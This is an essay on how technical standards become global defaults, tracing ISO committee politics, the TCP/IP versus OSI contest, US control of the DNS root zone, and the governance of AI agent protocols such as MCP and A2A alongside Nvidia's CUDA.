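Many standards go through committees, where having the best technology may not be enough to control the draft. At ISO and the IEC, a standard passes through five stages, from a proposal to a formal vote. The early stages fix its scope and main principles and the later ones its details, so those who take part from the start have the most influence. A draft can't return to an earlier stage unless members reject it outright. By the final vote, members are choosing between a finished text and no new standard, much as voters did on the Oregon ballot.

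Mattli and Büthe argue that some countries are first movers in the coordination game and others second movers largely by historical accident. European countries usually have a single national standards body, organised much like ISO, whose job is to pass information to firms and bring back one agreed position. The United States has several hundred bodies, including about 300 trade and industry associations and 130 professional and scientific societies. They compete with each other, earn much of their income by selling their own standards, and share news of international proposals only with their members. American firms therefore tend to learn of proposals late and to put forward several positions.

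The survey of 2001 and 2002 was designed to test this. Büthe and Mattli questioned standards managers in five industries (chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel) in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. They received 1,385 replies, a response rate of 32 percent, which is about twice what business surveys usually get. Some of the answers were:

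| | US firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Usually hear of a new standard at the preliminary stage | under 7% | over 11% |
| Usually know of it by the public enquiry, the last chance to influence it | under 70% | 83% |
| Often ask their national standards body to step in for them | 3% | 16% |
| How often first drafts differ from the firm's practice (2 is "sometimes", 3 is "about half of the time") | 2.42 | 2.06 |

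A European firm was also 11.5 percentage points less likely than a comparable American one to say that it rarely or never got involved in drafting. This comparison controlled for the firm's exports, switching costs, previous committee experience, and size. Size made no difference once the other factors were included.

The results fit the theory well, but the firms were reporting their own experience. Almost any other lasting difference between America and Europe could also have contributed, because the comparison is essentially between two systems. The five industries don't include software or telecommunications, where one product often wins in the market before a committee meets. The comparison also didn't account for how advanced each firm's products were, so we can't tell from it how far better technology can make up for hearing late.

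American firms were less keen on international standards than European firms in the same industries. They would have had no particular reason to be if committee work were simply engineers looking for the best technical solution, an older view that Büthe and Mattli attribute to the sociologists Thomas Loya and John Boli. On that view, a technological leader would win whenever its design was the best, regardless of how its country organised its standards bodies.

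### The pull of a large market

The main rival explanation is market size. In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Drezner measures a state's power over regulation mainly by the size of its internal market. He argues that global rules work when the United States and the European Union agree on them. When they disagree, each recruits other countries to support its own rules, as they did over genetically modified food.

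In 2012, the legal scholar Anu Bradford described how a large market can export its rules without negotiating, which she called the Brussels effect. A firm that sells in the European Union has to follow its rules there, and if making a second version for other markets would be expensive, the firm follows them everywhere. Bradford's conditions are a large market, regulators willing to write strict rules and able to enforce them, a target of regulation that can't easily move away, such as consumers, and a product or process that is costly to split into versions. None of these conditions requires Europe to lead in the technology. A rival that catches up technically doesn't take away the market either, so this influence may last much longer than influence from a head start.

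A dispute over skis gives some support to the market-size view. In 1986 a Japanese safety association adopted a standard that no foreign manufacturer's skis met, on the grounds that Japanese snow was different. The American and European governments started a dispute under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and Japan gave way, although by then the season's sales were nearly over. The American and European markets were both larger than Japan's, but their governments also had a trade agreement to appeal to.

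Büthe and Mattli think their survey counts against explanations based on state power. The United States and Europe had about equal political and economic resources, so if state power decided outcomes at ISO, neither side should have done systematically better, yet European firms did. American firms could have asked Washington for help, but about two thirds of them said they rarely asked the Department of Commerce. The survey is better evidence against the idea that governments direct the committees than against the idea that market size matters. Because the two sides were evenly matched, it can't show what happens when one market is several times larger than the other.

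A big market can also give force to standards that firms from elsewhere shaped through skilled committee work. Large developing countries such as India and Brazil increasingly base their regulations on international standards. An American firm that wants to sell there has to build to those standards, including ones that European firms did more to shape.

### When the advantages belong to different countries

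Suppose that one country has the best technology, a second has the largest market, and a third has the standards body that fits best with ISO. The explanations then predict different winners:

| Explanation | Whose terms prevail | If others match the best technology |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer model | The technological leader's, as far as the others' fallbacks are poor | Its terms weaken when the agreement is next open to change |
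| Go-it-alone power | Those of whichever country can run the arrangement without the rest | They last while staying out remains costly |
| Market size | The largest market's, at least for goods sold there | Little changes |
| Institutional fit | Those of the country that joined the drafting early with one position | Little changes |

These predictions mostly concern different places where a rule can be settled, so they conflict less than they seem to. A technological leader with a small market and a weak standards body has its best chance of shaping the rule before any committee meets, while it has the only working product and others can't write a competing draft. If the matter goes to ISO, the well-organised country gains the advantage. If regulators then make the standard compulsory, the largest market determines which version is worth building.

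The leader may try to keep the decision in the forum where it has the most influence. Mattli and Büthe mention that powerful states might set up a rival institution if they dislike the results of an existing one. But this requires go-it-alone power, which a leader with only a modest technical advantage may lack.

A country that holds all three advantages would win under every row of the table, so we can't tell from its success which of them mattered. Many American successes pose a milder version of this problem, because the United States often had the leading technology and a very large market at the same time.

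## How American internet protocols and naming rules became the world's

With the internet, these advantages favored different protocols, the sets of rules machines follow to exchange messages. Americans built the protocols that won, but in the 1980s the US government officially backed a rival set, which European governments, telephone companies and the international standards bodies also wanted.

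### What TCP/IP does

The two protocols that won were the Internet Protocol (IP) and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). Suppose a student in Lyon sends a photograph to a computer in Boston. Her computer cuts the file into packets, and IP labels each one with the numerical addresses of both machines. Routers along the way read the destination address and pass the packet to a neighbour closer to that destination. They don't keep track of the packets they forward, so packets may arrive out of order or get lost. TCP, which runs only on the two computers at the ends, numbers the data so that the Boston computer can put it back in order. The Boston computer acknowledges what it receives, and the Lyon computer resends the rest.

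With TCP/IP, the networks between two computers only have to forward packets, so very different networks can take part. The designers wanted this because the original protocol of the ARPANET, a research network that the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had run since 1969, could not cope with newer radio and satellite networks (Postel, 1981, *NCP/TCP transition plan*). Work on a replacement began in 1973. A university could join the resulting internet without scrapping its local network, so TCP/IP was itself a kind of gateway.

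Telephone companies preferred "virtual circuits", in which the network sets up a path before any data moves and keeps track of it, as in a telephone call. The historian Andrew Russell, in IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, writes that the companies and IBM were anxious to protect the revenues of their existing businesses. A Frenchman, Louis Pouzin, designed the alternative, the independent packet or datagram. In 1975 Pouzin and Vint Cerf, then at Stanford, submitted a datagram protocol on behalf of a group of American, British and French researchers to the telephone engineers' international standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested.

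The French government then gradually cut funding for Pouzin's network. Cerf went to ARPA, where he and Robert Kahn developed TCP/IP with a small group of contractors. The American lead at this point came more from having a wealthy funder that didn't need the committee's approval than from ideas, several of which were French or British.

### The standard that governments chose

Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) grew out of a new committee that the British computer industry proposed at ISO in 1977. OSI divided communication into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to email at the top, and committees were to write protocols for each. Computer engineers wanted datagrams and telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the committees included options for both, which made OSI larger and more complicated.

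OSI had nearly every official advantage. According to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015), the governments of almost every country opposed the internet, which they saw as a non-standard American technology. The Hall of Fame may be biased because it honours the winners of this dispute, but Russell gives a similar account, listing the European Economic Community, governments on three continents, and IBM and other leading computer companies among OSI's backers.

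In 1985 the US National Research Council advised the Defense Department to move gradually from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. But Donald Latham, the official who endorsed the move, acknowledged that nobody yet sold the OSI protocols, according to a history of this period on ETHW, an engineering history site.

The Commerce Department went further and made OSI compulsory in federal purchasing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the rule, which required agencies to use a set of OSI protocols called GOSIP when they bought network products with equivalent functions. Russell dates the mandate to 1988, while *GOSIP Overview* dates its adoption to February 1989 and the start of enforcement to August 1990. The rule applied only to new purchases and major upgrades, so agencies could keep running their existing networks.

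### How the research network got ahead

ARPA could require its own contractors to adopt TCP/IP. Postel's plan required every computer on the ARPANET to use it by 1 January 1983, and any computer that joined before then to use only TCP/IP. Until that date, a few relay machines that ran both the old and new protocols would pass messages between computers that had switched and those that had not.

Postel estimated how busy the relays would be by multiplying the number of computers that used only the old protocol by the number that used only the new one. An immediate even split of the 200 existing machines would have given 100 × 100, or 10,000. He expected most machines to run both protocols for a while, so his estimate peaked below 4,000, though he called the exercise "rather speculative". The relays were to shut down along with the old protocol. Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*,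 reads the progress reports as showing that the conversion actually continued until the middle of 1983.

ARPA could impose this order only on the few hundred machines it funded. TCP/IP attracted other users because it came free with a popular operating system. ARPA and the Defense Communications Agency had paid programmers to add it to several systems, including the version of Unix that the University of California, Berkeley, distributed to other universities. A computer science department that installed Berkeley's 1983 release could connect to the internet without having to choose a protocol. The companies behind today's AI agent protocols also give their code away.

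The National Science Foundation (NSF) then brought in the rest of the universities. In 1986 federal agencies were still running networks on several incompatible protocols, according to a history by Merit, the Michigan network organisation that later managed the NSF's backbone. The NSF chose TCP/IP for its own network, NSFNET, and required participants to use it. A university that wanted money for a connection also had to open it to all qualified users on campus, not only computer scientists.

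According to Merit, the NSF's first backbone linked five supercomputer centres and an atmospheric research centre at 56 kilobits per second and was overloaded by mid-1987. The NSF then paid for a faster one. *NSFNET*, the project's final report, lists IBM and MCI as the industrial partners, so IBM was helping to build the TCP/IP backbone while it was still heavily invested in OSI. The programme had cost the NSF about $200 million by 1995.

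The managers of the subsidised backbone also held the internet back by not allowing commercial traffic on it until 1992. Russell points out that this left OSI as the only option for businesses that wanted to connect different kinds of computers. OSI's backers had several years without competition from the internet in most of the market, but they had too few finished products to take advantage of this.

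Lottor (1992), in *Internet Growth (1981-1991)*, counted the computers, or hosts, on the internet from old registration tables and later from a program that searched the naming system. Savetz (1994), in *Number of hosts connected to the Internet, from 1981 through 1994*, gives the last figure in this table:

| Date | Hosts | State of the contest |
|---|---|---|
| August 1981 | 213 | ARPA is preparing to switch protocols |
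| August 1983 | 562 | The ARPANET has switched |
| October 1984 | 1,024 | ISO has published the OSI model |
| October 1985 | 1,961 | The Pentagon has endorsed OSI |
| December 1987 | 28,174 | The first NSFNET backbone is overloaded |
| October 1990 | 313,000 | The federal OSI mandate is in force |
| January 1992 | 727,000 | Commercial traffic is about to be allowed |
| January 1994 | 2,217,000 | A federal panel is reconsidering the mandate |

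Lottor treats his counts as minimums because he could not search about 800 of 17,000 domains in the last round. His program also missed many hosts before about 1988, so some of the jump between 1985 and 1987 may come from better counting. The later growth is too large for the change in counting to matter much.

These figures suggest that the ARPANET's head start had not yet decided the contest. A thousand hosts in 1984 were too few to lock in a world market, and the History of Computer Communications says that TCP/IP's growth up to the mid-1980s came from continued US government sponsorship, not market forces. By the time agencies had to buy OSI, however, the internet had about 300 times as many hosts as in 1984, so anyone who chose OSI would have had few people to communicate with.

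Noel Chiappa, an early internet engineer, thinks historians underrate the internet's head start in deployment. In *OSI*, a mailing-list reply to Russell's article, Chiappa (2013) calls the article pretty accurate but too concerned with the standards process. He argues that the head start was "a Big Deal" because people join a communication network to communicate. I think he is right about the late 1980s, but the explanation has to start with the subsidy.

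In models of lock-in, people adopt what they expect others to adopt, so it is puzzling that TCP/IP spread in the mid-1980s, when most of the industry expected OSI to win. But TCP/IP was a cheap stopgap, because the software was free and ran on machines people already owned. Many people installed it while waiting for OSI, which made OSI less likely ever to be widely adopted.

### Working programs against finished documents

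The two camps also differed in when they tested their protocols. The National Academies' *Status of DOD and ISO Protocol Implementations and Specifications* recounts that TCP and IP went through several major revisions in the 1970s, largely because researchers had used them and found problems. The internet's engineers later made this kind of testing a rule. According to the Internet Architecture Board's *Internet Standards* (1994), a protocol generally needed at least two implementations that worked together before it could become a full standard.

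An OSI standard had to pass through four stages of drafting, and anyone interested could take part. Russell describes delegates arguing over the difference between "you will comply" and "you should comply". IBM's representatives skilfully steered the discussion to suit IBM. A company that wanted to build to the finished standards had to buy paper copies from ISO. Marc Levilion of IBM France told Russell that OSI was much more complete than the free alternative, but that it was expensive, and a manager could just load the free one.

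In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an advocate of OSI, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation. Two years later, Pouzin wrote that governments and companies always recommended OSI, but that it was easier and quicker to connect different systems with TCP products.

Russell's *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war* (2006) takes its title from a phrase that the engineer David Clark coined in 1992 to describe how the internet community made decisions. That July, a board of senior members recommended that the community consider replacing IP, which was going to run out of addresses, with an OSI protocol. Hundreds of engineers objected and then removed their leaders. Russell sees this as bias against OSI. Crocker, who was on the steering group at the time, replies in *OSI* (2013) that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance, and that people were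 angry because the board chose it before the evaluation was complete.

Either way, the engineers had shown that the US government's early contractors no longer decided the matter. Authority over the protocols now lay with the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) notes that the IETF has no headquarters or formal members and that its standards are voluntary. But the engineers could not easily get existing networks to switch protocols. They defined their own replacement for IP in 1996, and in 2013 it carried about 1 percent of internet traffic.

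### How far other countries gave way

Washington dropped its mandate soon after officials noticed that agencies were working around it. Bradner (1994), in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*, a magazine column by an IETF member, reports that federal use of TCP/IP had kept growing despite the mandate. That year, a panel of nine federal staff members concluded that no single set of protocols met all the government's needs (NIST, 1994). The following May, NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) removed the requirement and allowed agencies to use open, voluntary standards such as the IETF's.

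Bradner observed that many other governments still had similar rules, but researchers in those countries were already using the internet. In January 1992, Lottor counted about 216,000 hosts under the domains of countries other than the United States, roughly 30 percent of all the hosts he found. Australia, Germany and Canada had the most. Britain's total had more than doubled in three months. Lottor warns that such swings probably come from problems in collecting the data, but Britain's academic network, which had planned to move to OSI, had also just begun to carry IP.

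This is good evidence of influence, because the followers wanted different protocols and spent years writing them, but still used the American ones. They also kept using them after American firms lost their lead in network equipment. In 2019 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei and its partners proposed a replacement called New IP at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, but it was not adopted.

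The result counts against two of the explanations from the previous section. Drezner expects a global rule to work when the United States and Europe agree on it, and in 1988 both officially supported OSI. ISO was also the kind of forum in which European countries were best organised. But the agreement between the United States and Europe had little effect, because neither could make private users wait for OSI products that didn't exist yet.

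But the followers were divided. Abbate's *Government, Business, and the Making of the Internet* describes mostly American computer manufacturers and mostly foreign telephone carriers competing to sell networks, with no one company or technology dominating. Researchers in Europe often wanted datagrams when their telephone monopolies did not, so for them the American protocols were closer to a first choice than to a concession.

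### The list at the top of the naming system

Publishing a protocol gives its author no continuing power over its users, but a naming system needs someone to keep the list of names, and whoever keeps it has continuing power over the people who rely on it.

When someone types an address ending in ".fr", her computer sends a query to a resolver, a machine that her internet provider usually runs, to find the matching number. If the resolver has no recent answer stored, it queries one of the root servers to find the machines that handle ".fr". Those machines direct it to the servers for that site, which supply the number. The root servers all give out copies of one short file, the root zone, which lists every top-level domain, such as ".com" or ".fr", and the servers responsible for it.

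The root zone gives its editor control over internet names. If the editor deleted ".fr", names ending in it would stop working for most of the world within about two days, as resolvers' stored answers expired. The machines would stay connected, and anyone who knew their IP addresses could still reach them. Anyone can publish a rival root zone, but its names work only for people whose resolvers use it, so almost nobody has a reason to switch first. The same network effect protects TCP/IP, which, unlike the root zone, has no owner.

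For a long time, there was hardly any institution behind the assignment of internet names and numbers. Jon Postel, who wrote the ARPANET plan, coordinated them at an institute of the University of Southern California. This work became known as the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA). The RFC Editor's *Assigned numbers*, an official list from the 1980s, gives the telephone number of Postel's colleague Joyce Reynolds as the contact for anyone who needed a number assigned. The institute depended on Pentagon money. *Network Communications Research Final Report* (Postel, Anderson and colleagues, 1990) was a report to DARPA, as ARPA was later called.

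A company called Network Solutions maintained the root file under an agreement with the US government. On 28 January 1998, Postel emailed eight operators of root servers and asked them to copy the file from his institute instead. They did so because they trusted him, even though the government had the contracts. A White House adviser, Ira Magaziner, soon had Postel reverse the change, and Postel said it had been a test.

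That June, the Commerce Department published a policy statement known as the White Paper. It proposed to transfer the naming system by September 2000 to a private, non-profit corporation that would represent internet users around the world. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California a few months later and took over IANA's work. But the department kept final authority over the root. If a country wanted to change the servers for its domain, ICANN had to check the request and the department had to approve it before Network Solutions, and later its buyer Verisign, could edit the file.

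### The challenge at Geneva, Tunis and Dubai

Other governments objected that one country's ministry had to approve changes to a list they all depended on. They raised this objection at the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN meeting held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. Between the two sessions, a working group proposed four models of oversight, some of which would have moved it to an intergovernmental body.

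In June 2005 the United States announced that it would keep its role in authorising changes to the root. In August the Commerce Department asked ICANN to delay a planned ".xxx" domain for pornography after American conservatives complained. The request gave critics an example of domestic politics affecting everyone's naming system, though the United States had not refused to edit the root. In September the European Union, which had until then been closer to Washington's position, proposed giving governments a larger role.

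The final text at Tunis recognised that all governments should have an equal role and responsibility in international internet governance, but it left control of the root unchanged. It also set up the Internet Governance Forum, where governments, companies and others could discuss the subject but not make binding decisions.

The proposer model from the previous section helps explain this. If the talks failed, the existing system would continue, which suited the United States, so it only needed to keep other proposals from succeeding. Its challengers were numerous and had a reasonable complaint, but they could either accept roughly the same system or build another root and risk cutting their citizens off from part of the internet.

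In December 2012 the dispute moved to Dubai, where ITU members were revising a 1988 telecommunications treaty. Russia and several other states had proposed giving states explicit rights over naming and numbering on their territory. They withdrew the proposal, but the final package still included a non-binding resolution on the ITU's role in the internet, as well as articles on network security and unwanted bulk messages. Opponents feared governments would use the articles to justify controls on content.

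Of the 144 states entitled to sign the new treaty, 89 did and 55 did not. The signatories included Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Brazil, Nigeria and Indonesia, but also South Korea and Mexico. The United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and nearly all of Europe refused, as did India and Kenya. Judged by the number of governments, this was a poor result for the American position, but it changed little in practice because the treaty bound only the states that accepted it and did not cover the root of the domain name system.

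### What the United States gave up in 2016

In June 2013 the American contractor Edward Snowden began disclosing how widely the National Security Agency was collecting internet traffic. The disclosures made it harder for Washington to present itself as a neutral caretaker of the root zone, even though the agency hadn't used the root zone for this surveillance and controlling it would not have helped the agency read anyone's email. In October the heads of ICANN, the IETF and other technical bodies called for ICANN and IANA to become more global at a faster pace. Brazil, whose president had been a target of the surveillance, agreed to host a conference on the subject.

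On 14 March 2014 the Commerce Department announced that it intended to end its role. It asked ICANN to organise a proposal and set conditions, including that it would not accept a government-led or intergovernmental replacement. The community took two years to agree on a plan. Senator Ted Cruz led a campaign against it in Congress, and four states sued to stop it, but a federal judge in Texas declined to intervene. The contract expired, and from 1 October 2016 changes to the root no longer needed the department's approval.

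One reading is that the United States lost control. Its technological lead had shrunk, most internet users now lived elsewhere, a majority had sided against it in Dubai, and Snowden's disclosures had damaged its reputation. The timing supports this. Washington had missed its own 2000 deadline for giving up its role by more than a decade, and in 2005 it had said it would keep the role. About nine months after the first disclosures, it announced that it would give the role up.

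On the other reading, the United States gave up a legal right in order to keep the system it preferred, without governments in charge. It had promised in 1998, before the challenges began, to give up that right. The right was also less useful than it looked, because using it to remove a hostile country's domain would have given every other country a strong reason to build an alternative root. In practice, the Commerce Department had been approving changes that ICANN had already checked, and officials called the role procedural.

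Oversight of the root zone passed from the US government to ICANN, an American-incorporated non-profit in which governments mainly give advice. ICANN's board can reject even their unanimous advice, but only with a 60 percent vote. Verisign went on editing the root zone file, now under a contract with ICANN. If the US government had lost the dispute over this role, it would have had to accept something close to what its opponents wanted, which was oversight by states through the UN or the ITU.

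I find the second reading more convincing about what happened and the first more convincing about the timing. Pressure made the legal right harder to keep, but Washington was still strong enough to choose who received it. Washington also kept some power over ICANN, which remains subject to American courts and sanctions law. In a case that ended a few weeks before the handover, an American appeals court refused to let people with legal claims against Iran seize its ".ir" domain through ICANN.

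The new arrangement faced a harder test in 2022, when Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's domains after the invasion. ICANN refused, saying its job was to keep the system working, not to punish. If the Commerce Department had still been approving each change, the request would have been a question of American foreign policy.

### The review of December 2025

The UN agreed at Tunis to return to these questions, and its twenty-year review gave governments another chance to change the arrangement. The preamble of a United Nations (2025) draft dated 13 December welcomed contributions from companies, civil society and engineers. But the process followed General Assembly rules, which give only states a vote.

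The negotiations were difficult until the end. According to Afnic, which runs the ".fr" domain, late objections challenged several dozen paragraphs, and a compromise fourth version also met objections a few days before the deadline. The Assembly's president then intervened. ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* records that the Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus on 17 December. The outcome made the Internet Governance Forum permanent, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*.

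CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* reports that a coalition of technical bodies called the outcome a positive signal for the multistakeholder model, in which governments share governance with companies, engineers and civil society. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, a record of the debate, describes continuing tension between that model and state sovereignty.

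Nine years after Washington gave up its legal role, states that disliked the arrangement let it continue without forcing a vote. That is better evidence of durability than anything from before 2016, when the United States could simply refuse changes. It doesn't show as clearly that those states agreed with the arrangement, since they may have accepted a consensus text because they didn't expect to win. The forum they made permanent was easy to accept partly because it still can't make binding decisions.

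### What the common system left to governments

Mueller and Yoo call standards "the dominant modality for governing digital technologies". That is true of how machines connect, but the same protocols run in countries with almost opposite rules about what people may read, because IP carries a packet regardless of its contents and anyone who controls a router can drop it.

China's filtering shows how little the internet's architecture prevents, because the filtering itself relies on Chinese networks following the American protocols. Equipment on those networks drops packets addressed to forbidden machines. It also sends false answers when someone looks up a forbidden name, so the user can't reach the site even if the root zone is intact. And it can forge the TCP message that signals the end of a connection, which causes both computers to disconnect.

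Democracies also applied their own content laws to the internet early on, rather than adopting American speech rules along with the American addressing system. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to keep French users away from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, which were legal in the United States. Yahoo argued that it couldn't tell where its users were. A panel of experts, including Cerf, estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70 percent of French users from their IP addresses, and more if it also asked them where they were.

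Governments have also made rules about where data must be stored. Since 2015 Russia has required companies to store Russians' personal data inside the country, and in November 2016 it blocked LinkedIn for failing to comply. TCP/IP can carry a file to any country, but a company with staff or customers in Russia has to consider whether the law allows it to send the file.

Some of these national measures could eventually affect the root itself. A Russian law that took effect in November 2019 provides for a national naming system that providers could use if the country were cut off from the global one. It would be a poor substitute for anyone who wants to reach foreign sites, but a state with a working copy would lose less if the talks broke down. The next UN review is due in 2035.

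## Which AI software interfaces have become defaults, and what their makers control

AI companies have recently had to settle how their products connect to other people's software. A language model on its own only produces text, so it has to operate other programs to look up an order or add a meeting to a calendar. A system that does this over several steps is usually called an agent. Most AI companies now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to make these connections. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024 and, as with TCP/IP, gave it away.

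### How an application uses a tool through MCP

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant what her company's travel policy says about train fares. In the terms of the Model Context Protocol specification, the assistant application is the host, the part of it that handles the connection is the client, and the program that gives access to the company's documents is the server. They work together as follows:

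1. The client connects to the server and states which version of the protocol and which features it supports.
2. The client requests a list of tools. The server sends back their names, what each does and what input it needs. One of them searches the documents for a phrase.
3. The application gives this list to the model along with the employee's question. The model picks the search tool and supplies the phrase "train fares", and the client sends that request to the server.
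4. The server runs the search and returns the text it finds. The application passes the text to the model, which writes the answer.

Developers can build the server without knowing which company's model will connect to it. Connecting ten AI applications to a hundred services could take up to 1,000 separate connectors without a common protocol, but it takes only 110 implementations if each application and service implements the same protocol once. Each new server also makes every compatible application more useful.

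Until July 2026, the first step was a separate exchange, after which the server could issue a session number for the client to include in every later request. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* compares requests under the old and new versions. Under the old version, a request failed if it reached a machine that had no record of the session, which made it awkward to spread a service's traffic over many machines. Now each request carries everything the server needs, so any of the service's machines can handle it.

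### How rivals came to share it

OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP in the spring of 2025. By the end of that year, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all used it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The non-profit Linux Foundation set up this foundation in December 2025 to look after software for agents. Anthropic co-founded the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and transferred MCP to it.

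| Date | Event | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | |
| December 2025 | Anthropic transfers it to the foundation | Over 10,000 public servers, 97 million downloads a month |
| July 2026 | The maintainers publish a new specification | Close to 500 million downloads a month |
| August 2026 | Alibaba joins the foundation, and so does Google's protocol for agents | 247 member organisations |
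| October 2026 | Ant Group, another Chinese company, is among the new members | 305 member organisations |

The download figures come from Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* and the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. They count downloads of ready-made code for building clients and servers. Automated systems often download the same code again each time they rebuild a program, so the number of users is certainly far smaller. The first figure also covers only two programming languages, fewer than the second, but growth was fast by any measure.

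The member counts are weaker evidence, because an organisation can join the foundation for its other projects. One of those projects is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and the foundation accepted in August 2026. MCP connects an agent to tools, while A2A lets agents built by different companies hand work to each other. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) explains that each agent publishes a card listing what it can do and how to contact it, which other agents read before delegating a task. More than 150 organisations back A2A. Google and Anthropic have each supplied a different part of the same system, and neither had to give way to the other.

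MCP is a strong example of rivals adopting a leader's terms, but a weaker example of their doing so when they wanted something else. OpenAI launched its own plugins for ChatGPT in March 2023, when it had far more users than Anthropic, but dropped them about a year later, so it gave up little when it adopted MCP. It is too early to judge whether MCP will outlast Anthropic's position near the front of the field.

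The July 2026 specification was a small test of whether adopters would stay with MCP, because programs that depended on session numbers have to be rewritten. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft publicly supported the new version, and the maintainers promised that features being phased out would keep working for at least twelve months. None of the large adopters appears to have left over the change.

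Adoption in China would be the strongest evidence that MCP has become a default, since Chinese companies have the most reason to avoid depending on an American company. The newsletter AI Central reports that Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for agents in September 2026 with MCP built in. Huawei's platform came with more than 5,000 general-purpose MCP components and runs on Huawei's own processors and version of Linux. Alibaba's platform manages MCP servers alongside models, under Alibaba's own security and audit controls.

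There is some first-hand evidence of Alibaba's involvement. The company joined the foundation as a gold member, the second-highest tier, but its technology chief's published statement was about affordable access to AI and didn't mention MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). Ant Group was more specific in the foundation's October announcement, committing to work on how agents communicate and carry out tasks across systems (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The evidence of Huawei's involvement is still second-hand.

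### What Anthropic gained and what it kept

In December 2025 Anthropic's directory for Claude listed just over 75 connectors built on MCP. By July 2026 it listed over 950, and millions of people were using them every day, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Other companies did much of the work of building them. Without a common protocol, many of those companies would probably have written a connector for ChatGPT first and one for Claude later, if at all.

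Anthropic's rivals can use the same servers, however, so this seems to protect Anthropic from exclusion more than it gives the company an advantage. Anthropic also doesn't seem to have had much of a head start with the new version. Cloudflare, which runs infrastructure for websites, supported it from the first day, while Anthropic was still introducing it across the Claude products.

Anthropic's staff still have a great deal of say over the text of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), although AI Central is right to conclude that the makers of MCP and A2A kept no authority over how adopters use them. Under MCP's governance rules, a group of core maintainers, including engineers from OpenAI and AWS, votes on proposed changes, and the lead maintainers can veto any decision. The two lead maintainers are David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol at Anthropic, and Den Delimarsky, who works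 there, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) notice of Delimarsky's appointment.

Seats in the governance of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) belong to individuals, so an engineer who changes employer keeps hers. According to *Agentic AI Foundation*, a 2025 blog post by the programmer Simon Willison, a founding platinum membership of the foundation cost $350,000, but it doesn't buy a vote on the specification. Under MCP's description of roles, the lead role is reserved for the project's founders and passes only by succession. When Anthropic transferred MCP, it said this governance structure would stay the same. The Linux Foundation did gain a say over changes to the governance rules.

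The veto gives MCP's lead maintainers limited power because MCP has an open licence. If they blocked a change that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all wanted, those three could publish their own version and take most users with them. MCP also has no equivalent of the internet's root zone. Anthropic decides which servers appear in Claude's directory, but OpenAI makes that decision for ChatGPT.

### Whether the rules on login and consent are binding

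MCP also covers how applications should behave, because the tools they run can delete files or send money. In the specification, words like "must" are binding only when written in capitals. The rule that an application must get the user's explicit consent before running a tool uses lowercase, and it appears in a list of principles that, according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets stricter rules on authorisation, meaning how a program proves that it may use a server, but they apply only to those who choose to use authorisation.

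| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Requiring authorisation to use a server | Optional |
| Following MCP's procedure for it over the web | Recommended where a server requires authorisation |
| Rejecting access tokens issued for a different server | Mandatory within that procedure |
| Getting the user's consent before running a tool | A principle, not enforced by the protocol |
| Getting consent separately for each application, at proxy servers | Mandatory |

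The last rule, from the Model Context Protocol (2025) security guidance, requires proxy servers to get a user's consent for each application. A proxy connects many applications to an outside service, such as an online drive. Once a user has approved one application, her browser stores a record of the approval. Without the rule, an attacker could register his own application with the proxy and send her a link. If she opened it, the drive would find the record and skip the consent page, giving the attacker access to her files.

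The maintainers can also drop such rules. The November version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) required users to approve every "sampling" request, in which a server has the application's model write something for it. A 2026 draft omits that rule. The July release then marked sampling for removal, though existing programs can keep using it for at least a year.

Even the mandatory rules are binding only in that a program that ignores them doesn't conform to the specification. AI Central notes that adopters need no certificate, so nobody routinely checks whether they comply. A bank in Frankfurt and a ministry in Beijing can therefore both run MCP while setting their own, quite different rules on what an agent may do without a person's approval.

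### Nvidia's CUDA and the cost of keeping control

Nvidia took the opposite approach with CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to run general calculations on its graphics chips. Programmers write in an extended version of a common language such as C++, and Nvidia's tools translate the code into instructions for its chips. Nvidia's libraries supply fast versions of the operations that AI models need most, such as multiplying large tables of numbers. CUDA is free but runs only on Nvidia's chips, so the company earns the money back by selling hardware.

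Leaving CUDA means rewriting code and tuning it again for another chip, often without the libraries and experienced staff that built up around Nvidia's chips. This gives Nvidia far more control than Anthropic has over MCP. Nvidia decides which chips and features CUDA supports and can change the terms of use. Its licence restricts people from using the output of its tools to make CUDA programs run on other companies' chips, the sort of obstacle to converters we would expect from Farrell and Simcoe's account.

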